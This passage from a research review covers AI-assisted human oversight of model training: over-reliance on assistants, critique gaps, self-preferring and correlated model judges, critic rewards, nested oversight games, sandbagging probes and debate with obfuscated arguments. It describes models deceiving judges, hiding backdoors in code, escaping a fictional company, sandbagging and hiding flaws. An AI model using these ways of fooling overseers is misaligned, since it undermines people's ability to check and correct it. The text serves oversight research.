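| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Human accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
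| Human accuracy when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% → 10.7% | 14.2% → 6.8% |

People agreed with the model more often when they had help, whether or not the model was right. They corrected about a fifth of its mistakes with help, compared with more than a third without it.

Here, "the model was wrong" means that the model's verdict on the item was wrong, not the answer or plan that people were judging. For example, the model was wrong if it called a robot's safe plan unsafe. Over-reliance can therefore lead people to reject good work as well as accept bad work.

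The verdict also came from the model working alone, and sometimes differed from what people saw. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini's own answer was correct, but its subtasks led the three assisted judges to three different wrong directors. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people. This may be why candidate answers lowered human accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points.

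Hiding the model's ranking did little to help people notice a correct alternative. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on a task about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would have done much better. The reasons Sonnet gave for its first choice were probably more convincing than those it gave for the right answer.

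The subtasks often left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the judge. In one example from the task about preferred replies, Gemini wrote three questions, the last of which was which reply was better overall, and answered them all. Unaided, all three judges had chosen the reply that the user preferred, but with this help all three chose the other one.

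The study doesn't prove that the help caused these differences, because Shi and colleagues collected the judgements in separate rounds and their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. The people who received help may have differed from those who didn't, but that wouldn't easily explain the main pattern. A less capable group should have been less accurate whether the model was right or wrong, but the assisted groups were less accurate in one case and more accurate in the other.

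Shi and colleagues corrected two problems in the data that had nearly led them to the wrong conclusions before they calculated the results above. Some items had extra unaided judgements from an earlier round, and a vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so unaided people looked better than they were. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but hardly any of the answers people gave with subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

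### Help that makes judges more lenient or more strict

Help made people more lenient when they judged household robot plans. They wrongly rejected fewer safe plans, but they also wrongly accepted more of the detailed plans that were unsafe. Their accuracy on those unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

They moved toward the model's own mistakes. Among the detailed plans with only short tasks, unaided people correctly refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe plans that people refused, while people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. The unaided judgements on robot plans came from only 11 people, so the exact figures may depend a good deal on who they were.

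On the deception task, Sonnet tended to make the opposite mistake. In some items, a trading agent that had received an insider tip reported to its manager. Unaided people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while Sonnet correctly judged only two that people called deceptive.

Shi and colleagues describe one of these items in detail. The agent had bought shares after repeated tips, and its report stated that the tips had played a part in the decision. All three unaided judges correctly found the report honest. The assistant offered a reason for each verdict. Its reason for "deceptive" was that the agent was trying to obscure its real reason for the trade, and its reason for "honest" was that the agent had partly disclosed the tip. All three judges who had this help called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the unaided judges, so they seem to have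 had doubts but followed the assistant anyway.

This is a false rejection of an honest answer, caused by the help the judges received. The researchers picked the example because help had changed every judge's verdict, so it can't show how often this happens. But if a laboratory used such verdicts as a reward, the agent would learn that disclosing a tip is no better than hiding it. An assistant's effect on each kind of error depends on which mistakes the assistant itself makes, and a laboratory would need to measure that effect separately for each task.

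### Choosing between the human and the model

People and models make different mistakes, so another approach is to collect their verdicts separately and decide which one to use for each item. Researchers call this routing or hybridisation. If somebody could always pick the correct verdict whenever either source had one, the accuracy would be

model's accuracy + opportunity

For Sonnet and unaided people, this is 65.3% + 12.7%, or 78.0%. The improvement over the better of the two sources always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk. By this measure, the help in the study cut the possible improvement by nearly half, from 12.7 to 7.1 points for Sonnet and from 13.2 to 6.8 points for Gemini.

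People were worth including even though they were less accurate than either model. They corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Two models may make many of the same mistakes, so a second model is not necessarily a good substitute for a person.

Nobody knows in advance which source is right, so real systems rely on clues such as confidence. Jain and colleagues used the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority verdict of several people otherwise. On all 1,918 sentences, this routing was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for unaided people. It worked because people were right on 71.3% of the 280 difficult sentences, compared with 60.5% for the model. The researchers chose the 62% threshold partly because it gave the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly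 smaller on new ones.

When people judged the difficult sentences using search results and quotes, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the unaided verdicts came from the first round, while many of the people who judged with quotes could already have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, unaided people reached 90.3% with the same routing rule.

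This kind of routing can't correct mistakes that the model makes confidently. The model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged. Its confidence on the other 125 or so was above the threshold, so no person would have looked at them.

Routing worked less well for Shi and colleagues, who tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of judge. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone. One of the simpler rules compared agreement among the three people with agreement among the model's repeated answers, and used whichever source was more consistent. On the items set aside for testing, this rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%, whereas a perfect choice between the sources would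 have reached 79.1%.

The main difficulty was again confident mistakes. On the unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict five times out of five on 39 plans that people had judged correctly, and the rule kept Sonnet's verdict on all of them. Some rules hardly used people's verdicts, and one chose Gemini's verdict on 98% of the test items.

Jain and colleagues had an easier problem in some respects, because they had one task and a model built for it, whose confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Shi and colleagues had to make one rule work for eight different datasets. On some of them, but not all, people were more likely to be right when the model was uncertain.

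Assistance can also undo the benefit of routing low-confidence items to people. In the insider-trading example, the model's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to people. They would have corrected the model's mistake on their own, but would have repeated it after seeing the model's suggestions.

### Evidence that the judge can look up

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success, with an assistant that did give verdicts. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment in favour of the company suing. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, attorneys have an average of about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers examined 188 approved cases and found that 4% had a major defect that should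 have prevented the judgment, and that in 10% the amount should have been lower.

The assistant checks each requirement and recommends whether to treat it as satisfied. It supports each recommendation with quotes or tables from the case, which it highlights in the original documents. In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The benefit was greatest for requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents, where the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%.

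This task suited an assistant well. Lawyers and court staff had drawn up the list of requirements, so nobody had to decide what mattered in a case. Most of the work was finding the right passage in a file of about 55 pages, which takes much longer than reading it. A student could compare the recommendation with the highlighted passage in a few seconds. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, a participant who found a relevant legal rule online would still have to understand how it applied.

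Even in a court file, a claim that something is missing is hard to check. The assistant can highlight a signed declaration, but if it reports that there isn't one, the student may have to search the whole file to be sure.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts can recognise bad advice. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, first without help and then after seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI scores with wrong ones. Of the 26 wrong scores suitable for analysis, nine were too generous and 17 were too harsh. The experts rated how much they agreed with each score. For a randomly chosen pair of one planted and one correct score, there was a 77% chance that the experts would agree less with the planted one, compared with 50% for guessing.

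The experts could therefore recognise many of the wrong scores, though far from all. They had already watched the videos and formed their own opinions, and the researchers had told them to verify the scores instead of copying them. The researchers also excluded errors that the experts couldn't have checked from the video. The planted scores were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale, and subtler mistakes would be harder to recognise.

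With the AI scores that the researchers had left unchanged, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. That drop probably overstates the benefit, because the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, which may have moved those scores closer to the AI's.

### How accurate the assistant has to be

Whether help improves overall accuracy also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it adds *x* points when the assistant is right and costs *y* points when it is wrong, overall accuracy rises only if the assistant is right more often than

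*y* / (*x* + *y*)

In the study by Shi and colleagues, *x* was 7.3 and *y* was 16.1 for candidate answers, so the model had to be right more than 69% of the time to raise human accuracy. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and human accuracy fell slightly. For subtasks, the threshold was 56%. Gemini was right about 63% of the time, and human accuracy rose.

This may also help explain why verdicts with reasons did not help overall in the fact-checking study. People judged the sentences the model was least certain about, and its verdict was wrong on about 40% of them. Verdicts with reasons might have raised accuracy on the full set, where the model was wrong only 12% of the time.

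But the formula also shows that a better assistant can make human judging look more reliable than it is when researchers report only overall accuracy. Suppose the model giving the candidate answers was right 95% of the time and the effects on people stayed the same. Human accuracy would rise by about 6 points, but people would correct only about a fifth of the model's mistakes, compared with more than a third without help.

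## Using the model under training as the assistant

The model under training is an obvious choice of assistant because its help keeps pace with its answers as they improve. Saunders and colleagues add that, because the same model wrote and criticised their summaries, they expected the critic to have any information the writer had about mistakes in them.

A model may make a mistake that it can detect, possibly because detecting an error is easier than avoiding it. For example, it might suggest rounding the sensor readings because that is common advice, then find, when asked to look for flaws, that the total would still get stuck. Training may also have taught it to write what judges like, even when it could detect that the answer is wrong.

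The model can help the contractor only if it explains the flaw in terms she can follow, its critique doesn't repeat the mistake in the answer, and its reward favours accuracy over persuasion.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model:

- **Generation (G):** writing an answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** telling whether an answer has a flaw.
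- **Critique (C):** describing the flaw so that a person can confirm it.

To put these abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and used each ability to pick one. G is the quality of an answer picked at random. D is the quality of the answer that the model rates as less likely to have a flaw. For C, the model writes a critique of each answer, and a person rates how valid and severe each critique is. C is the quality of the answer with the milder critique.

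One way to measure quality is to count how often the chosen answer beats a random one of the two. A random choice scores 50%. A perfect choice scores only 75%, because half the time the random answer is already the better one, which counts as half a win. The gaps are the differences between these scores:

GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

Suppose the model's discrimination scores 65% and its critiques score 58%. The GD gap is then 15 points, the GC gap 8 and the CD gap 7. On the sensor question, a model would add to the CD gap if it gave a 90% probability that the rounding answer had a flaw, but could only criticise the answer for being short. It would also add to the gap if it wrote a convincing critique of the carry answer, which has no flaw.

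Saunders and colleagues tested five models of different sizes. People found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the worst. The flawed summaries from larger models were also harder to criticise. But larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than smaller models did of theirs. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect this trend to hold in general, and didn't know whether it would continue after reinforcement learning.

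Larger models showed no clear sign of closing the gap between detecting and explaining. For summaries, the CD gap was positive and about the same at every model size. Results were mixed on four artificial tasks with known answers. The gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions, meaning that critiques were a more reliable guide to the better answer than the model's own discrimination. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on the reading questions.

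Both negative and positive gaps are hard to interpret. A negative gap may arise because C includes a check on whether each critique is valid, so a lucky guess counts in the model's favour, while D includes no such check. A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has detected a particular flaw it can't describe, because it may, for example, have recognised the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor.

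### What the gaps mean for training

In what they call a highly speculative discussion, Saunders and colleagues consider a task that people can judge correctly only with the help of critiques. If the model is worse at critiquing than at answering (a negative GC gap), it can write good answers but can't always explain why worse ones are worse. Judges then have no reason to mark the worse answers down, and training produces answers that look good but aren't. A laboratory should therefore want the model's critiques to be at least as good as its answers.

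Closing the CD gap is a more ambitious goal. A model with no gap could explain to people what is wrong with every poor answer it can detect. While a gap remains, the judge will accept some misleading answers that the model could have recognised.

A positive GD gap suggests the simpler option of using the model's own discrimination as the reward, but the model learns to discriminate from human labels. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security weakness that nobody has discovered. People would label code with this weakness as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still point out the weakness if it could predict that people would confirm it once shown. A good critique might likewise correct the contractors' mistake about the carry answer.

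One of their own tests had the opposite result. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and had their largest model write several critiques of each. They scored each summary by the critique that the model predicted people would find most helpful, with a stronger critique meaning a lower score. Adding more critiques improved accuracy, but it levelled off below the accuracy of asking the model whether each summary had a flaw.

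This test imitates a training method in which an answer fails whenever the judge upholds a critique of it. For this task, that method might be worse than ordinary training on human verdicts. The result may be partly due to the model favouring minor complaints over serious ones when it judged which critiques were helpful. Saunders and colleagues point out that the mistakes in the human labels may have been mostly random, and that critiques should have a bigger advantage where people make systematic errors. In recursive reward modelling, a person reads the critiques and then judges the answer herself, so she can ignore a complaint that is valid but trivial.

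### Models that favour their own answers

A model may be able to explain flaws in general but overlook those in its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models acting as judges preferred their own answers. The paper used questions with known answers to test whether this was bias or whether the models' own answers were better. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but often because those answers were right. Harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own wrong answer, was most persistent on questions that the model answered badly. Having the model reason at length before its verdict reduced this.

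Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model is likely to misjudge answers to a question it can't answer itself, whoever wrote them. They therefore compared how a model votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference by probability.

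Recent models still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Telling the models which one had written each answer reduced the effect only slightly.

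This study compares against other models, not doctors, so it can't show which ranking was right. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels. It measures how much more a judge model favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for unrelated judge models. The difference was positive for most pairs. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses data from a study of models' preference for model-written text and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

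Self-preference may matter less in RLHF than these studies suggest. Both answers usually come from the model under training, so a general liking for its own text would favour neither. A related bias could still do harm. According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues found that models favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can predict well, more than people do. If the model under training usually writes the rounding answer, the carry answer may have higher perplexity for that model. An assistant with this bias would then help to make the carry answer even rarer.

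### Shared mistakes

An assistant without such a bias can still repeat the mistake in the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often if they share a developer or an architecture, and also if both are accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that harder questions explain little of this. It also warns that people may come to rely more on AI oversight just as the overseers' mistakes become more similar to those of the models they check.

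*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors in model judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a rough calculation, if one of two such judges makes a mistake, the other makes it too about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company, so switching to another company's model may not help much.

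Some of these shared mistakes may not be mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judge models and ordinary language models disagreed with human raters in the same places. Both kinds of judge may have read the criteria too literally, but the raters may also have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. The data weren't enough to separate these explanations.

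All these studies compare different models or different kinds of judge. If the answerer and the critic were the same model, they would presumably share even more mistakes. Joint training gives the critic all of the answerer's mistakes along with its knowledge. Those mistakes can also lead to correct answers being penalised, for example if the model shares the contractor's mistake about the strange line in the carry answer.

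### What the assistant's reward teaches it

A laboratory could reward a critic when the judge agrees with it, when the judge rejects the answer, or when a later check proves the critic right. The sensor question shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the critic can either object to an answer or report that it found no flaw:

- For the carry answer, 70% of judges believe the false objection, and 40% accept a report of no flaw.
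- For the rounding answer, 50% believe the true objection, and 65% accept a report of no flaw.

The table gives the critic's average reward for each choice, assuming that judges reject the answer if they either believe an objection or don't accept a report of no flaw.

| Critic earns 1 if… | Carry answer: object | Carry answer: no flaw | Rounding answer: object | Rounding answer: no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
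| the judge agrees with the critic | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| the judge rejects the answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| a later check proves the critic right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the critic is rewarded when the judge agrees with it, it learns to tell judges what they already believe. When a judge is mistaken, the critic objects to the correct answer and approves the wrong one, so it adds nothing to the judge's own opinion. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls a reporter that fails this way a human simulator, because it gives the answer a human would believe instead of what the model has learned.

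A critic rewarded for getting answers rejected learns to object to both answers. It does at least point out the flaw in the rounding answer, so this reward is useful when a critic would otherwise not report flaws. That is a particular danger when the same model writes the answer and criticises it. If its reward as a critic rises when judges approve its answer, it will learn to hide the answer's flaws.

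Only the later check teaches the critic to be right about both answers. But it requires ground truth, as the training of Xie and colleagues' critic did, and it does not measure whether the judge understands the critique. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* proposes measuring an assistant by whether people can answer questions correctly after using it. As a reward, this would favour clarity as well as accuracy, though it also needs questions with known answers.

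A reward based on facts can still have loopholes. The same essay describes a model that explains what activates individual neurons in a network. Another language model uses each explanation to predict the neuron's activity, and the first model is scored on how well those predictions match the real activity. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that the explanations have probably become easier for the predicting model to use, without necessarily becoming more accurate. No experiment seems to have compared all three rewards directly.

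### Flawed judges in a word game

One small experiment used a simplified version of the party game Codenames to test which weaknesses in a judge an assistant can make up for. The model under training, based on Llama 2, receives six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue until it guesses a bad one. The score is the number of good words it guesses.

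The judge was also a program, and the researchers gave it one of three flaws. A lazy judge ignored two of the good words, so it sometimes rated a clue too low. A negligent judge ignored two of the bad words, and a biased judge underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue, so both sometimes rated clues too high.

In the first version, the judge estimated the score without help. In the second, called consultancy, the model listed the good words that its clue was meant to match, and the judge only had to decide whether the program would guess them all. In the third, a critic trained alongside the model claimed that the program would guess a particular bad word before one of the listed words, and the judge checked up to three such claims.

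The researchers also tested how easily the model could exploit each flaw. In some runs, they gave the model extra reward when the flawed judge rated its clue higher than a flawless judge would. If a method still works when the model is rewarded for fooling the judge, its success is less likely to be luck. The table shows the true scores. Where there are two figures, the second is from runs with this extra reward.

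| Judge's flaw | No help | Consultancy | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

Help made up for a judge's flaw completely when it took over the step that the judge did badly. Listing the intended words meant that a lazy judge no longer had to look through the good words, and the critic meant that a negligent judge no longer had to look through the bad words. Neither kind of help could correct a biased judge, who still had to make the final comparison, but both limited the damage when the model tried to exploit the bias.

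Negligence looked like a fairly minor problem without the incentive, but with it the unaided judge valued the clues at 4.00 when they were really worth 1.73. A test that uses only ordinary training could therefore miss a serious weakness.

These results provide little evidence about false objections, because a judge could settle each of the critic's claims with one comparison and none of the flaws made a judge too ready to believe the critic. Also, only the model giving clues had an incentive to cheat. If one model had played both parts, the critic might have had one too. The runs with a critic also took twice as many training steps as the unaided runs, and each step involved training a second model.

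### When the overseen model is stronger

If the assistant is a fixed model, the model under training may eventually outgrow it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how fast oversight gets worse as this happens. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a stronger opponent, which they call a Houdini. Each language model gets a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

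1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

They then compare these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. In their theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests four games between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which is the model being overseen. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a secret enemy among its members. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful feature in a program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

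In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid their backdoors better.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. The estimates below are for a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

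| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success falls further as the gap grows.

Using the model under training as the assistant would remove this gap in ability, but that might not be enough. In the fitted trends for Backdoor Code, the Guard has the advantage over an equally capable Houdini among less capable models, but the Houdini has the advantage among the most capable ones. The model under training also isn't a trusted Guard, since judges are using it to check its own work.

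The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The models were prompted to deceive, and training might make them better at it. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and the calculation treats the steps as independent, although a failure at one step could easily make failure at the next more likely.

### Training a separate overseer

Another option is to train a separate model that specialises in oversight. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* argues that such a model could oversee better than a much larger general one. Its main evidence is the model that explains neurons, which outperformed GPT-4 at that task despite being based on a model with only eight billion parameters.

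*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for a more general version at the research organisation Transluce. The overseer would learn from many experiments on the model it oversees. Each experiment is a short program that changes something about that model, such as its prompt or its internal activity, and measures the effect.

One example program checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test. It gives the model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, then compares the quality of its work. The overseer learns to predict which kinds of task produce a large difference. The longer text of *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets a target of about 100,000 such programs, mostly adapted from published papers, with 10,000 different inputs each.

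Steinhardt argues that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because the correct result is whatever the program produces. The overseer therefore gets no reward for persuading a judge, which partly avoids the problem with rewarding agreement. In the sandbagging example, however, another language model rates the quality of the work. If that model can't recognise good work, the program's output will record the ratings correctly but be wrong about the quality. The same problem arises with any answer that only a judge can assess.

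A commenter on the earlier essay pointed out that a model might learn to deceive a separate overseer if laboratories used the overseer's verdicts as a reward. Using the overseer only for occasional audits would give the model less opportunity to learn to deceive it, but would also make the overseer less useful.

A narrower kind of separate assistant, a lie detector that helps people label training data, has already been used in training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models under training grew from one billion to 405 billion parameters. But the detector was unreliable when its own training data differed from the data used to train the model. It could then flag so many honest answers that it was impractical for people to review them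 all. A laboratory that rejected every flagged answer without review would train the model not to give those honest answers.

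## Debate between two models before a judge

A judge who has only a critic to help must spot false objections alone. In a debate, a second model defends the answer. If the critic tells the contractor that the strange line in the carry answer is redundant, the defender can show her why it isn't. This should help correct answers more than wrong ones, because the defender can rebut a false objection with the truth but can rebut a true one only by misleading the judge.

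### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version as a game with five rules:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Whatever one model gains, the other loses, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

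Both debaters can be copies of the model under training, which improves by playing against itself, as game-playing systems did at Go and chess. After training, the model can answer users without a debate. People wouldn't have time to judge every training debate, so a reward model could judge most of them.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A false answer usually needs more false statements to support it, and the opponent only has to expose one of them. If the claim is true, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim is true as an empirical question, and the answer could differ between subjects and judges.

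A holiday example in "AI safety via debate" shows why the judge should hear the whole exchange. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the third statement would have picked Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should therefore end when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because by switching it admits that its first answer was beaten.

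### A debate about the sensor question

Suppose one model defends the carry answer, another defends the rounding answer, and the contractor has her usual five minutes. The second model argues that the strange line does nothing, because the new total, minus the old total, minus the number just added, always comes to zero, and the contractor agrees.

The defender replies that the line comes to zero only if the addition worked, and that here it didn't. According to the user, the total stays at 16,777,216 while readings keep arriving. Suppose a reading of 0.98 arrives. The old and new totals are both 16,777,216, so their difference is 0, and subtracting 0.98 leaves −0.98. The program uses this result to add the lost 0.98 to the next reading.

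The dispute now depends on one subtraction, which the contractor can do in her head. The attacker can't plausibly deny that the total stays the same, because the user reported it. It also can't fall back on its own fix, which would leave the total unchanged too.

The debate worked because it ended on a fact the contractor already had. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters need some facts they can't fake. For example, two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

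Debate can also settle disputes about calculations that are too long to read. Suppose the two models disagree about the total the corrected program would reach after fifty million additions. One states the total at the end and at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They then split that half in the same way. After 26 rounds they disagree about a single addition, which is all the judge has to check.

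Irving and colleagues use this kind of halving to show how powerful debate could be in theory. If the debaters play perfectly and have enough turns, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which a classifier saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels.

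### Debaters who avoid the point

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 that used people as debaters. Most of the questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

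Free discussion didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions. One pretended not to understand a question about the density of an iceberg, then changed the subject by asking another question. The attacker in the sensor debate could do the same and use up the contractor's five minutes talking about the general dangers of rounding errors.

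Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debaters pick one disputed claim and devote the next round to it, and they let the final, narrow claim decide the debate. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by saying they had meant something else whenever an opponent attacked a claim. To counter this, the researchers introduced cross-examination. A debater can question several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other, and show the judge where their answers conflict. This is easy to arrange with models, but the human experiments had to approximate it, for example with teams of two.

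One remaining problem was the rule that an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with an argument too big for either side to understand.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about fifty million additions, the objecting model can calculate every intermediate total, so it knows which half contains the mistake. Often a debater knows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found.

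Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any smaller factors. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows it does, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it, so there are none at all. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could always tell could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere.

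Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. But they constructed misleading arguments for every physics question they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish these from honest ones.

To defend a wrong answer, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if that answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the claim in support of the answer, then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which ones. Honest arguments could look just as unwieldy. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be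 at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debaters often can't write out their arguments in full, though doing so would help. An argument that is short enough for a model can become too long to write out when each step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

The judge then has a dilemma. Suppose that honest and dishonest arguments each have 1,000 steps, that each dishonest one contains a single false step which neither debater can find, and that the judge has time to check ten steps at random. She finds the false step in 1% of the dishonest arguments and has to decide what to do with the others:

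- If she accepts any argument that nobody has refuted, she approves all the honest arguments and 99% of the dishonest ones. Youden's *J* is 0.01, so training hardly favours correct answers, and a model can get almost any wrong answer approved by attaching a long enough argument to it.
- If she rejects any argument that she can't check in full, she approves none of the dishonest arguments but none of the honest ones either, and *J* is 0. A model then learns to avoid correct answers that need a long justification.

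The judge could catch half the dishonest arguments by checking 500 steps, but debate would then save her little work. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are fairly small, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates that an honest model can win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

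In earlier designs, the opponent had to find the weak claim in an argument. In this one, the opponent only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and the model making the argument chooses which claim to examine. The first model is the prover and the second is the estimator. A debate about a yes-or-no question runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover is more likely to earn a small initial reward if this probability favours its answer.
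2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
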